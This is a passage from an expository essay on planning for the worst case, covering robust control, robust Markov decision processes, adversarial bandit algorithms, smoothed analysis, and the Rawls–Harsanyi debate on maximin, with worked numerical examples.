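If q and σ are both 60, then f and d are both 10, and the system goes out of control if the real m is just over 1 percent too high. If q and σ are both 10,000, an excess of 0.01 percent is enough. The controller is still optimal for the noise it was designed for, and the engineer can't tell from its optimality that it is so sensitive to errors in m.

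The filter predicts how the system will respond to u and treats any difference between prediction and measurement as noise unrelated to u. This assumption fails if m is wrong, because the error causes a difference proportional to u. The controller reacts to this difference with more control, which makes the next difference larger.

Doyle pointed out that engineers had often increased q or σ deliberately, following control folklore that this made a design less sensitive to errors. In his example, increasing either one makes the design more sensitive. He advised designers to test the margins of every design, and suggested that adding fictitious noise when designing the filter might improve those margins.

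### A disturbance that pays for its energy

H-infinity control drops the assumption that disturbances are random. It is named after a measure of how strongly a system amplifies its input at the worst frequency. *Competitive Control* (2021) describes the aim as minimizing the worst-case gain from the disturbance's energy to the controller's cost, where energy is the sum over time of the disturbance's squared magnitude. A controller achieves level γ if, starting from rest, its total cost is at most γ² times the disturbance's energy for every possible disturbance.

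This requirement can be written as a zero-sum game. The controller picks u to minimize the cost and an opponent picks w to maximize it, but the opponent pays γ² for each unit of energy. (γ² has the same role as θ, the price that Hansen and Sargent's opponent pays for distorting a model.) *Ternary Policy Iteration Algorithm for Nonlinear Robust Control* (2020) gives the general equation for the game, which one can solve by hand for a system with a single variable:

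dx/dt = ax + u + w, with running cost x² + u²

If a is positive, x grows by itself unless the controller holds it back. Suppose that the value of the game from a starting point x is px² for some positive number p. At each moment, the two sides then choose u and w to minimize and maximize

x² + u² − γ²w² + 2px(ax + u + w)

where the last term is the rate at which px² changes. The best choices are u = −px for the controller and w = px/γ² for the opponent. With these choices the expression has to be zero, which gives

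(1 − 1/γ²)p² − 2ap − 1 = 0

p = (a + √(a² + 1 − 1/γ²)) / (1 − 1/γ²)

Once p is known, the guarantee no longer depends on anyone playing the game. For any u and w at all, the same expression equals

(u + px)² − γ²(w − px/γ²)²

If the controller sets u = −px, the first square is zero and the rest cannot be positive. Adding up over time from x = 0 shows that the total of x² + u² is at most γ² times the total of w², whether the disturbance w comes from a gust, a steady wind or a saboteur.

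Because of the two squares, neither side's best choice depends on the other's current one, so the order of moves does not matter here. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) mainly uses the version with simultaneous moves to train a controller for a quadrotor drone.

For a = 1, the results are as follows. The last three columns are averages when w is random noise of intensity 1, the case for which the ordinary controller is optimal:

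| Design | p | Worst cost per unit of energy | Average x² | Average u² | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 2.41 | 3.41 | 0.35 | 2.06 | 2.41 |
| γ = 2 | 3.10 | 2.41 | 0.24 | 2.29 | 2.53 |
| γ = √2 | 4.45 | 1.75 | 0.14 | 2.87 | 3.01 |

The strongest design roughly halves the worst-case cost, but in random noise it uses 39 percent more control effort, measured by u², and its average cost is 25 percent higher. The middle design lowers the worst case by 29 percent and raises the average cost by only 5 percent. However, the ordinary controller's worst case of 3.41 is already below 4, the limit corresponding to γ = 2, so an engineer who needs only that limit has no reason to change controllers. As γ falls towards 1, p grows without limit, and no real motor could supply the required control.

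The table also leaves out delays in the measurement of x reaching the controller, which the opponent was not allowed to cause. The ordinary controller keeps the system stable with a delay of up to 0.52 time units. The design for γ = √2 protects better against disturbances but tolerates a delay of only 0.31, because reacting more strongly to old information does more harm.

Engineers can also put a fixed limit on the disturbance's energy instead of a penalty. *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (2026), the first part of a series, limits the total energy over time, and a companion paper limits the energy at each stage. A total limit suits a disturbance that ends, such as a single storm. With total energy of 1, the disturbance can push the ordinary controller's x to 0.59 at most, and then its energy is used up. A limit at each stage suits a disturbance that may never stop, such as a constant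 wind. If the disturbance may be as large as 1 at every moment, it can hold x at 0.71 forever.

*Distributional robustness in minimax linear quadratic control with Wasserstein distance* (2021) weakens the opponent further by letting it choose only the probability distribution of the disturbance.

### Model errors and the small-gain theorem

Doyle's example failed because a number in the model was wrong. A game against an opponent can help guard against such an error because the error acts on the system like a disturbance whose size depends on the system's state. If the true growth rate is 3.22 and the engineer's model uses 1, the real system behaves like the model with an extra push of 2.22x. For γ = √2, the opponent's best disturbance, px/γ², is also 2.22x. A constant error in a coefficient can therefore produce the same push as an opponent who watches the system and responds at every moment.

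The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, says when such errors are harmless. Measure the size of a signal by the square root of its energy, and let the system's response be x and u taken together. Suppose that the controller keeps the response to at most g times the size of the disturbance, and that the model error returns a push of at most δ times the response. An outside push of size 1 causes a response of up to g. The error turns this into a new push of up to gδ, which causes a further response of up to g²δ, and so on. The total response is at most

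g + g(gδ) + g(gδ)² + … = g/(1 − gδ)

provided that gδ is less than 1. A microphone in front of its own loudspeaker works the same way. If each trip around the loop makes the sound weaker, it dies away, and if each trip makes it louder, the result is a howl that nobody intended.

The third column of the table gives g², so the ordinary controller has a g of 1.85 and is safe against any error with δ below 0.54. The design for γ = √2 is safe up to 0.76. These limits are exact when only the size of the error is known. The second design reaches its limit and fails when the growth rate is 17 percent higher than expected and the control has only 26 percent of its expected strength.

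Model error is the best reason to imagine an enemy in control design. The error has no aims, but the engineer doesn't know which error her model has, and feedback can amplify the effect of even a small one until it matters. Averaging over random noise doesn't account for this amplification, because noise that is independent of the controller does not grow when the controller reacts to it.

### Removing impossible errors

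The small-gain test is cautious because it uses only the size of the error. If the engineer knows the strength of the control exactly and is unsure only about the growth rate, the design for γ = √2 works as long as the true rate is below 4.45. This allows an error of up to 3.45, more than four times the small-gain limit of 0.76. The smaller limit protects against a weak control, which she has already ruled out.

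In larger systems the waste can be much worse. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, describe a measure that considers only errors of the form that can occur. The matrix M describes how the rest of the system carries signals from the outputs of the uncertain parts back to their inputs. The engineer lists the uncertain parts, and the permitted errors Δ are matrices with one block for each part and zeros elsewhere. The structured singular value, written μ, is

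μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest permitted Δ that makes the loop unstable)

where the size is the largest factor by which Δ can stretch a vector. A large μ therefore means that a small error is enough to cause trouble.

Take two uncertain parts with errors δ₁ and δ₂. The output of the second reaches the first with its size multiplied by 100, and the output of the first reaches the second multiplied by 0.01:

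| | From part 1 | From part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To part 1 | 0 | 100 |
| To part 2 | 0.01 | 0 |

A signal that goes once around the loop passes through both parts and is multiplied by 100 × 0.01 × δ₁δ₂, or δ₁δ₂. The loop is stable as long as both errors are smaller than 1, so μ is 1. The small-gain test uses only the fact that M can multiply a signal by 100, so it allows only errors below 0.01. It guards against a leak from the input of part 1 straight to the output of part 2, which M would multiply by 100. If the parts are a motor at one end of a machine and a sensor at the other, there may be no such path.

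Much of this difference comes from the choice of units. If the engineer measures the signals of part 2 in units a hundred times smaller, both entries of the matrix become 1, and the small-gain test gives the right answer. The physical system is the same, so μ does not change. Packard and Doyle use this to calculate an upper bound on μ by searching over all such changes of scale for the one that makes the ordinary gain smallest. This is a convex problem that computers solve efficiently. For certain simple structures, the bound equals μ.

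Designing a controller to minimize μ is much harder than calculating this upper limit for a given controller. In 1993, Packard and Doyle knew of no way to make even minimizing the upper limit a convex problem. When some errors must be real numbers, such as an error in a mass, μ is also hard to approximate, as the title of Fu's *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* indicates. The small-gain test allows for errors that cannot happen, but it is easy to calculate.

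### Robust Markov decision processes

The same trade-off appears when decisions come in steps and the outcomes are uncertain. In a Markov decision process, a system is in one of several states. At each step, the decision maker picks an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to its next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may use everything she has seen so far. In a robust Markov decision process, she knows only that the transition probabilities lie in an uncertainty set, and she wants the policy with the highest worst-case total reward.

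Without further conditions, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, as Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. In the proof, the system moves around a network and earns a reward at only one point. The worst case delays each return to that point for as long as possible, and the longest possible delay is a tour through every other point. Calculating the worst case would therefore determine whether such a tour exists, which is itself NP-hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the difficulty remains even when the uncertainty set is convex.

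The usual remedy is again rectangularity, which here means that nature may choose the probabilities for each system state separately. The worst case then splits into many small problems. The value v of each system state s satisfies

v(s) = highest, over her choices in s, of the lowest, over nature's choices in s, of [expected reward + discount × expected v of the next system state]

A computer can start from any guess for v and apply this equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With a discount of 0.9, a hundred rounds shrink the error to less than a thirty-thousandth of its original size. If the sets are also closed and convex, some optimal policy depends only on the current system state.

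The drawback of this convenience is that the opponent has too much freedom. A boat that moves through the water at 10 miles per hour has to cover 24 miles to an island and 24 miles back, in a steady current of at most 2 miles per hour in an unknown direction. The trip takes at most 5 hours, because a current that slows the boat to 8 miles per hour one way speeds it up to 12 the other way. A rectangular opponent can reverse the current at the island, which slows the boat both ways and makes the trip take 6 hours. A captain who planned for this opponent with fuel for five and a half hours would stay in port, despite having enough fuel for any steady current within the limit.

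Under rectangularity, the decision maker also gains nothing from keeping records, because nature's past choices do not limit its next one. Grand-Clément shows that if nature may choose new probabilities in every period after seeing the system state, any uncertainty set gives the same result as the smallest rectangular set containing it. Rectangularity is the right model for an adaptive opponent, but most transition probabilities that engineers estimate from data describe a fixed process.

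One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much this matters. It can be told as a daily bet on the weather. Each day the player bets either that tomorrow will be like today, which pays 0 if she is right and −1 if she is wrong, or that it will be different, which pays 1 if she is right and −1 if she is wrong. The chance of a dry day is unknown, but it is the same after dry days as after wet ones. Her guaranteed long-run average depends on what she assumes and on whether she learns:

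| Opponent and player | Guaranteed average per day |
|---|---|
| Chance may differ after dry and wet days | −1/3 |
| One fixed chance, player ignores the past | −1/3 |
| One fixed chance, player learns from a single day | −1/4 |
| One fixed chance, player keeps estimating it | −1/9 |

The rectangular opponent makes tomorrow like today with probability 2/3, after both dry and wet days, so both bets lose 1/3 on average. An opponent who must keep the chance of a dry day fixed cannot do this. Against a player who learns, his best choice is to set that chance at 2/3 (or 1/3, by symmetry). At 2/3, she still loses an average of 1/3 on each bet after a dry day, but after a wet day she bets on a change and wins an average of 1/3. Since two days in three are dry, her overall average is −2/9 + 1/9 = −1/9.

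### Weaker opponents that are still solvable

Some recent work looks for sets that restrict nature more than rectangularity does but still allow efficient calculation. In one model, called "lightning does not strike twice", nature normally follows the expected probabilities but may depart from them at most k times. This is the budget of errors from robust optimization, applied over time. Suppose a delivery route has ten legs, each of which takes one hour, or five if the road floods. A rectangular opponent floods every leg, and the trip takes 50 hours, but with k = 2 it takes at most 18. The problem stays easy to solve because the policy has to track only one extra number, the count of departures nature has already used.

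However, the decision maker must be able to see that number. A changed probability is usually harder to notice than a flooded road. If a machine breaks down, she may be unable to tell whether nature raised the risk or the breakdown was chance. The same requirement applies to k-rectangularity, a generalization that Grand-Clément describes, in which the past can leave nature with at most k different sets of future options.

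Another proposal, r-rectangular sets, treats all the transition probabilities as mixtures of a few hidden factors, so nature cannot change them in one system state without affecting others. Grand-Clément shows that this restriction does not improve the worst case of any policy that uses only the current system state, provided that rewards do not depend on where the system goes next. The worst case is the same as if nature chose separately for each system state and action, because the worst choice for each factor is the same everywhere and nature never has to trade off one state against another.

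In *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, Wang and Si (2026) place no such restriction on the set, but they require nature to choose one member at the start and keep to it. They argue that this fits how uncertainty often arises. When all the probabilities come from the same data, an error in one has to be consistent with the others. For example, patients' chances of recovery may depend on shared factors such as age and genetic background.

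Their main result is that a decision maker who cares about the long-run average can learn instead of looking for the worst case. If a policy's regret grows more slowly than time for every member of the set, its average approaches the best possible for whichever probabilities are true, and the policy is also optimal against the worst member. The highest average she can guarantee is the one she would get if nature picked the least favourable probabilities and told her what they were, which is −1/9 in the weather bet.

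A policy can do very badly at the start and still have a good long-run average, because any finite loss averages out to zero over an endless number of days. Learning policies have to keep experimenting, and Wang and Si show that their total shortfall from the guaranteed average can keep growing, for example with the square root of time. To limit this shortfall, their own policy begins each stage with the best response to the worst-case model, while a sequential test, descended from the one Wald devised in 1943, checks whether the data fit that model. If the data do not fit, the policy switches to learning for the rest of the stage. Stages become longer and false alarms rarer, and the total expected shortfall stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs.

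This is a more sensible use of the worst case than always planning for it, since the policy drops that assumption when the evidence contradicts it. It requires that nature be fixed and that mistakes be reversible, which means roughly that the decision maker can always return to any system state that matters. Wang and Si give an example without the second condition in which the regret of every policy grows in proportion to time. If a decision maker must choose between two unmarked doors, one of which locks behind her, she learns which was better only after choosing, and she cannot go back if she chose the one that locks.

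## Learning in hostile and indifferent environments

A learner who prepares for an enemy may learn more slowly when no enemy exists. Researchers measure this slowdown in the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler has K machines and plays one in each of T rounds. She sees what that machine pays, a number between 0 and 1, but not what the others would have paid. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the problem to clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient, and give modern examples such as choosing which advertisement to show.

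### Regret over many rounds

Savage's regret compared one act with the best act for the same state. Regret in the bandit problem compares a whole series of choices with the best single machine:

regret after T rounds = highest expected total from any one machine − the gambler's expected total

If regret grows more slowly than T, the gambler's average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Regret doesn't measure how generous the casino is, since she has none if every machine pays nothing. To give her high regret, an enemy must therefore let some machine pay well and keep her from finding it.

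This quantity is technically the pseudo-regret, because its benchmark is the machine with the highest expected total, not the one that happened to pay most. The difference matters even in an honest casino. If two machines each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, the gambler can't make a mistake, so her pseudo-regret is zero. But after a million rounds, the luckier machine will have paid, on average, about 280 more than she can expect to earn.

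### UCB and stable averages

Suppose first that each machine's expected payoff never changes. For this case, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule called UCB1, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The gambler tries every machine once. After that, with t the number of rounds so far, she plays the machine with the highest score:

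average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / number of times she has played it)

The second term is a margin for error, which is large for machines she has rarely tried. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds one machine has averaged 0.60 over 900 plays and another 0.45 over 100. Their scores are 0.72 and 0.82, so she plays the second machine, in case its low average was due to bad luck.

Let Δ be the gap between the best machine's expected payoff and an inferior one's. As long as both averages are within their margins of the truth, the inferior machine can have the higher score only if twice its margin exceeds Δ, which is no longer possible after it has been played about 8 ln T/Δ² times. Each of those plays adds Δ to the regret on average, so each inferior machine adds at most 8 ln T/Δ, plus a small constant for the rare occasions when an average is outside its margin. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins had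 already proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of T.

### EXP3 and rewards that an enemy fixes

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, dropped the assumption of stable averages. An enemy may write down any sequence of payoffs for each machine before play begins. Their algorithm, EXP3, gives every machine a weight wᵢ, which starts at 1, and repeats these steps:

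1. Play machine i with probability pᵢ = (1 − γ) × wᵢ/(sum of weights) + γ/K.
2. Divide the payoff received by the probability of having played that machine. This is the machine's estimated payoff for the round, and every other machine's estimate is zero.
3. Multiply each weight by exp(γ × estimate/K).

The division in step 2 makes the estimates right on average. If a machine would have paid 0.5 and the gambler plays it with probability 0.1, its estimate is 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. This works for any payoff that the enemy chose before the gambler's random draw. Spreading the share γ evenly over the machines ensures that she will notice if a bad one improves.

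With γ suited to T, the regret is at most 2.63√(TK ln K) for every possible sequence of payoffs. The table compares the two guarantees for two machines whose expected payoffs differ by 0.1:

| Guarantee | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1, if averages are stable | 737 | 1,106 |
| EXP3, for any payoffs | 310 | 3,097 |

Between these two columns, the EXP3 bound grows tenfold and the UCB1 bound grows by only half. EXP3 has the lower bound in the first column, so the difference between the bounds can't be read simply as the loss from assuming an enemy. For a gap of 0.01, UCB1's bound after a million rounds is about 11,000, which is more than the 10,000 a gambler would lose by always playing the worse machine.

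In the EXP3 paper, Auer and colleagues attribute the difference between the √T and log T bounds to the order in which the machines and T are chosen, rather than to hostility. The logarithmic bound holds for fixed machines as T grows, while the √T bound covers the worst machines for each T, even if their payoff distributions are fixed. Detecting a gap of Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² plays, so in a million rounds a gap of 0.001 is barely detectable, and missing it can add up to 1,000 to the regret, which is √T. The paper proves that for any algorithm and any T, there are K machines with fixed payoff distributions that cause a regret of order √(KT).

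Assuming an enemy therefore reduces the gambler's winnings only when the machines' payouts differ clearly and the gambler plays for a long time. Even then, the bounds may exaggerate the loss. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, simulated machines with fixed payout odds for up to ten million rounds and found that UCB1 and EXP3 performed roughly alike.

### Why a predictable player loses

UCB1 contains no randomness, so anyone who knows the rule can work out what the gambler will do. Take two machines, and let the enemy set to zero every payoff that she is about to collect. Both averages stay at zero, so only the margins matter, and she always plays the machine she has tried less often. If she breaks ties in favour of machine 1, she alternates between the two. The enemy can therefore write the whole sequence in advance:

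| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 pays | **0** | 1 | **0** | 1 | … |
| Machine 2 pays | 1 | **0** | 1 | **0** | … |

The payoffs in bold are the ones she received. After a million rounds she has earned nothing, while each machine's payoffs add up to 500,000. A gambler who chose a machine by coin toss every round would have earned about 500,000 from the same sequence and had no regret.

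*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives the general proof. Against any deterministic algorithm, nature can pay 0 on the chosen option and 1 on all the others. The algorithm earns nothing, while some option pays in at least half of the rounds. The result is worse for the algorithm when there are more options. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the best of K options pays 0 in at most T/K of the T rounds, so with ten machines the gambler misses one that pays at least nine times in ten.

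A learning rule can fail even when the environment isn't malicious. If two roads are congested on alternate days, a driver who uses UCB1 to choose between them and starts on the wrong day will choose the congested road every day. An indifferent environment is unlikely to match a complicated rule this way, but a regular cycle can match a simple one.

An enemy who tampers with honest payoffs can also do a lot of damage with small changes. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, considered an attacker who sees each choice and payoff and can alter the payoff before the gambler learns it. He can make her play an inferior machine of his choice in nearly every round, and the total size of his alterations grows only like √(log T), where T is the number of rounds. This square root is about 3.0 at ten thousand rounds and 3.7 at a million. The attack works because UCB1 seldom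 returns to a machine that looked bad in a few early trials.

### One algorithm for both settings

A gambler who doesn't know whether the machines' average payoffs are stable would like regret of order log T if they are and √T if they are not. In 2012 Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins proposed an algorithm that gets close to both. It starts by assuming stable averages, tests that assumption continually, and switches permanently to a defensive method if the test fails. The algorithm needed T in advance, and its regret bound against an adversary was worse than the best possible by a logarithmic factor. In 2014 Yevgeny Seldin and Slivkins started instead with a defensive method, EXP3, and modified it to do better when averages are stable.

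Zimmert and Seldin removed the remaining logarithmic factors with an algorithm that neither tests for an enemy nor switches. Tsallis-INF uses losses, which are 1 minus the payoffs, and estimates them by the same division as EXP3. If Lᵢ is the estimated total loss of machine i, the gambler plays it in round t with probability

t/(Lᵢ − x)²

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. EXP3 uses an exponential function of the estimates in place of this inverse square.

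A rough calculation shows why the inverse square suits honest machines. After t rounds, an inferior machine's total loss exceeds the best machine's by about Δt, so the gambler plays it with probability roughly t/(Δt)², or 1/(Δ²t). For a gap of 0.1, this is about 1 percent in round 10,000 and 0.01 percent in round 1,000,000. Summing the extra expected loss, Δ × 1/(Δ²t), over all T rounds gives about (ln T)/Δ, the logarithmic growth she wants. Exploring more would add too much loss, and exploring less would too often leave her settled on the wrong machine.

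For the two machines in the earlier table, the bounds for the simpler version of the algorithm are:

| Guarantee for Tsallis-INF | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| If averages are stable | 545 | 747 |
| For any payoffs | 567 | 5,658 |

The bound for stable averages is lower than UCB1's. A refined version comes within a factor of 2 of the best possible long-run regret on hard honest problems and within a factor of 15 of the best possible bound against an enemy. (The logarithmic bound requires a single best machine, but simulations by Zimmert and Seldin suggest that only their proof needs this.)

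They also simulated a casino where the same machine is always best but the general level of losses changes. In some periods the best machine's average loss is 0 and the others' is Δ, and in other periods the averages are 1 − Δ and 1. Each period is 1.6 times as long as the one before. These shifts hardly affected Tsallis-INF, but UCB1's regret grew almost in proportion to time. When losses rise everywhere, a UCB1 player sees the average of her usual machine get worse, while the average of a machine she hasn't tried recently still reflects the earlier, lower losses.

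Thompson sampling failed in the same simulation, although it chooses at random. It draws a plausible average for each machine from the gambler's current beliefs and plays the machine with the best draw. The gambler still forms those beliefs by assuming that the averages are stable, so randomizing alone isn't enough. Zimmert and Seldin designed the simulation to expose this weakness, but nothing in it reacts to the player. A business whose sales rise and fall with the economy could face similar conditions.

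In a casino that is neither fully honest nor fully rigged, an enemy may alter otherwise stable payoffs by a limited total C. Tsallis-INF's logarithmic regret bound then rises by at most 2C. This guarantee requires the enemy to set the payoffs before the gambler draws a machine, so it does not cover Zuo's attacker, who acts after seeing which machine was drawn.

Some guarantees cannot be combined. Peter Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang proved in 2016 that an algorithm with the optimal logarithmic pseudo-regret cannot also have the best possible high-probability bound against an enemy. *Best of both worlds* (2026) treats a different task, in which the gambler experiments for a fixed number of rounds and then names the best machine. On honest machines, her best strategy is to drop the poor ones early and use her remaining trials on the close contenders. Against an enemy this is dangerous, because a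 machine she has dropped may pay well later. No learner can have the optimal error rate in both settings, so one that is optimal against an enemy must fall short of the optimal rate on honest machines.

Researchers have since extended the double guarantee to more complicated choices. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026) gives bounds for many agents who share information only with their neighbours, and *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) covers choices among combinations of options. For ordinary repeated choice, preparing for an enemy who fixes the payoffs in advance now weakens the regret guarantee by little more than a constant factor.

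### Opponents that react

Regret compares the gambler's earnings with the total payoff set for one machine over the rounds she actually played. In an oblivious environment, she would have earned that total by playing the machine in every round. If the casino owner reacts to her choices, he would have set different payoffs had she played differently, so the total no longer shows what she would have earned by staying with that machine.

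Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) give an extreme example in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. The owner watches which machine the gambler tries first. If it is machine 1, every machine has a loss of 1 in all later rounds, and otherwise every machine has a loss of 0. All the machines are equally good in any given round, so her regret is zero whatever she does. Yet if she began with machine 1, she loses 1 in every later round, and she would have avoided all of those losses by starting with a different machine.

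They therefore define policy regret, which lets the opponent react to the alternative as well:

policy regret = the gambler's expected total loss − the total loss she would have had by playing the best single machine from the start

In the example, her policy regret is about pT, where p is the probability that she tries machine 1 first. The owner can set this trap on whichever machine she is most likely to try first, so with two machines p is at least one half. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every adaptive opponent. As with the door that locks behind the decision maker, the gambler cannot correct her mistake.

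EXP3 is also vulnerable to an opponent who simulates it and sets each machine's loss equal to the probability that the algorithm is about to play it. As soon as EXP3 raises a machine's probability, that machine's loss rises too. The probabilities even out, and with two machines the gambler loses about one half per round. If she stayed with one machine instead, the simulated EXP3 would keep lowering that machine's probability, and its loss would fall towards zero. Her ordinary regret from following EXP3 is still low, because the machines have almost the same loss in each round she actually played.

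Arora and colleagues also found that learning is possible when the opponent remembers only the gambler's previous m choices. A fee for changing machines is an example with m = 1, since it depends only on the current choice and the previous one. The gambler divides the rounds into blocks of length τ, plays the same machine throughout each block, and gives her learning algorithm only the block's average loss. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only choices of that machine, so she sees the losses she would incur if she always played it.

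If the original algorithm has a regret of √T, ignoring constants, the block version has a policy regret of at most

√(Tτ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term increases with τ because longer blocks leave fewer chances to learn, and the second decreases because she changes machines less often. For a million rounds and m = 1, blocks of 100 make each term 10,000, compared with √T = 1,000 in an oblivious environment. In general, the best block length is of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) proves a lower bound of the same order, so even an opponent with a very short memory can slow learning considerably.

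Many opponents are self-interested rather than hostile or indifferent. A seller whose customers use algorithms to choose among offers, for example, cares about their losses only when he profits from them. Hartline compares what such an opponent can gain by manipulating a learner with what he could gain by announcing a fixed strategy and letting the learner adapt to it. Manipulation can sometimes gain him more if the learner's algorithm only keeps ordinary regret low, but not if it keeps swap regret low. Low swap regret means that the learner would have gained little by replacing one option with another every time she chose it. This is a stricter standard because it allows a different replacement for each option.

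### Worst cases that small errors remove

EXP3 protects the gambler by adding randomness to her choices, but in some problems the environment adds randomness to the enemy's choices instead. The best-known case is the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. It moves from one corner of the set of permitted plans to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed programs with n variables for which a common version of the method visits all 2ⁿ corners. With 50 variables, a computer that checked a million corners per second would need about 36 years. In practice, the method usually finishes quickly.

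Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, explained this gap with a measure between the worst case and the average case:

smoothed running time = highest, over all inputs, of the average running time after small random errors change the input

An enemy picks the linear program, but chance then changes its coefficients by normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. Spielman and Teng proved that for a version of the simplex method this running time is polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ. By 2018, according to *Smoothed Analysis of the Art Gallery Problem* (2018), the best bound for d variables and n constraints was of order

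d²√(log n)/σ² + d⁵(log n)^(3/2)

Making the errors ten times smaller multiplies the first term by 100. The bound must grow without limit as σ approaches zero, because an enemy with perfect control of the coefficients can still use Klee and Minty's linear programs.

If the average running time near every input is at most M, then at most 1 percent of the perturbed versions of any program take longer than 100M. Slow programs therefore can't fill an entire region, and someone whose data contain ordinary measurement errors is unlikely to encounter one, whatever problem she is working on. This guarantee is stronger than showing that slow programs are rare overall, which could be true even if an entire region of realistic programs were slow.

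This reassurance holds only if the coefficients really contain random errors. Many coefficients in practical programs are exactly 0 or 1 because they describe which parts belong together, and no measurement error affects them. A company that lets strangers submit programs to its solver can't rely on random errors either, since an attacker can choose the exact coefficients that make the solver slow.

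Small random errors can also reveal a danger, as in the PILOT4 problem, where they were enough to ruin the ordinary optimal plan. That plan is safe only if its coefficients are almost exactly right. Klee and Minty's programs are slow to solve only under the same condition, so small random errors tend to make them easier. Both cases look bad in a worst-case analysis, but an engineer facing an indifferent environment has good reason to worry only about the PILOT4 plan.

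## When assuming the worst is justified

Protecting against the worst case usually means giving something up. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the worst outcome is, how much the decision maker knows about its probability, and whether the danger changes in response to her defences.

### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue about how to organize a society. He imagined people choosing its basic institutions without knowing whether they themselves would be rich or poor, talented or not. He thought they should choose as if they might end up in the worst position. Rawls did not recommend the rule for everyday use. He thought it suited choices that meet three conditions:

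1. The chooser has no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
2. She cares little for anything she could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that she could hardly accept.

The farmer choosing between wheat and sorghum may or may not meet these conditions. Sorghum guarantees a payoff of 5, while wheat guarantees only 2 but could yield 10. If his family starves on less than 4 and he can hardly use anything above 5, the second and third conditions hold. If the payoffs are profits and he has savings, a bad year with wheat is only disappointing, and the extra profit from a good year is valuable to him.

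The starving farmer needs to know very little about the weather. In his table, he starves only if he plants wheat and the year is wet, when wheat yields 2 instead of the 10 it yields in a dry year. Let starvation have a value of 0, either sorghum harvest a value of 100, and a good wheat harvest a value of 101. If p is the probability of a wet year, wheat has an expected value of 101(1 − p), so sorghum is better whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. He can plant sorghum without knowing whether p is 5 percent or 60 percent. Rawls later gave the first condition only a minor role.

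The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacked maximin with an example from ordinary life. A New Yorker has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The plane might crash, so maximin tells her to take the dull job, however small the risk. By the same reasoning she could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi thought that anyone who lived like this "would soon end up in a mental institution". (He assumed that she could not die in New York. If a taxi might kill her there, both jobs have the same worst outcome and maximin recommends neither, which is hardly an improvement.)

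The job offer does not meet Rawls's conditions, since the New Yorker can look up how often planes crash and she cares a great deal about the better job. Harsanyi granted in reply that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but only where maximizing expected utility gives the same or nearly the same advice. The starving farmer is such a case. This makes maximin redundant for anyone who can supply rough probabilities and values. For someone who can't, it is still a useful shortcut when Rawls's second and third conditions hold, because the missing probabilities then probably matter little.

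*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to concentrate on bad outcomes. One is that we don't know the probabilities, and the other is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when we do. Accident statistics give the New Yorker the probabilities, so the first reason no longer applies to her, but the second still can. The extra weight must have some limit, though, or she would again have to avoid bridges.

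Harsanyi also disliked what maximin implies for justice. If a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, maximin favours the one who is also dying of cancer, because he is worse off, even though the other would recover completely. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed because they started from different moral ideals, not because of a technical error in decision theory. A society may well have a duty to its worst-off member, but a job seeker has no similar duty to plan for her worst possible outcome.

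### The break-even probability

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and averts a loss of 1,000. If the danger has probability p, the expected loss is 1 with the safeguard and 1,000p without it, so the safeguard is worth buying if p is above 0.1 percent. Maximin compares only the worst losses, 1 and 1,000, so it selects the safeguard at any probability, even one in a billion, where the expected loss averted is one millionth.

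The decision maker needs to know p only well enough to tell whether it is above or below the break-even figure of 0.1 percent. Experts whose estimates run from 1 to 20 percent disagree about the danger, but they would all buy. If their estimates run from 0.001 to 1 percent, they disagree about whether to buy. Buying then wastes at most 1, while not buying could raise the expected loss by 9, so caution is reasonable. If every estimate is well below 0.1 percent, the only good reason to buy is that losing 1,000 would do the buyer more than 1,000 times as much harm as losing 1, for example by bankrupting her.

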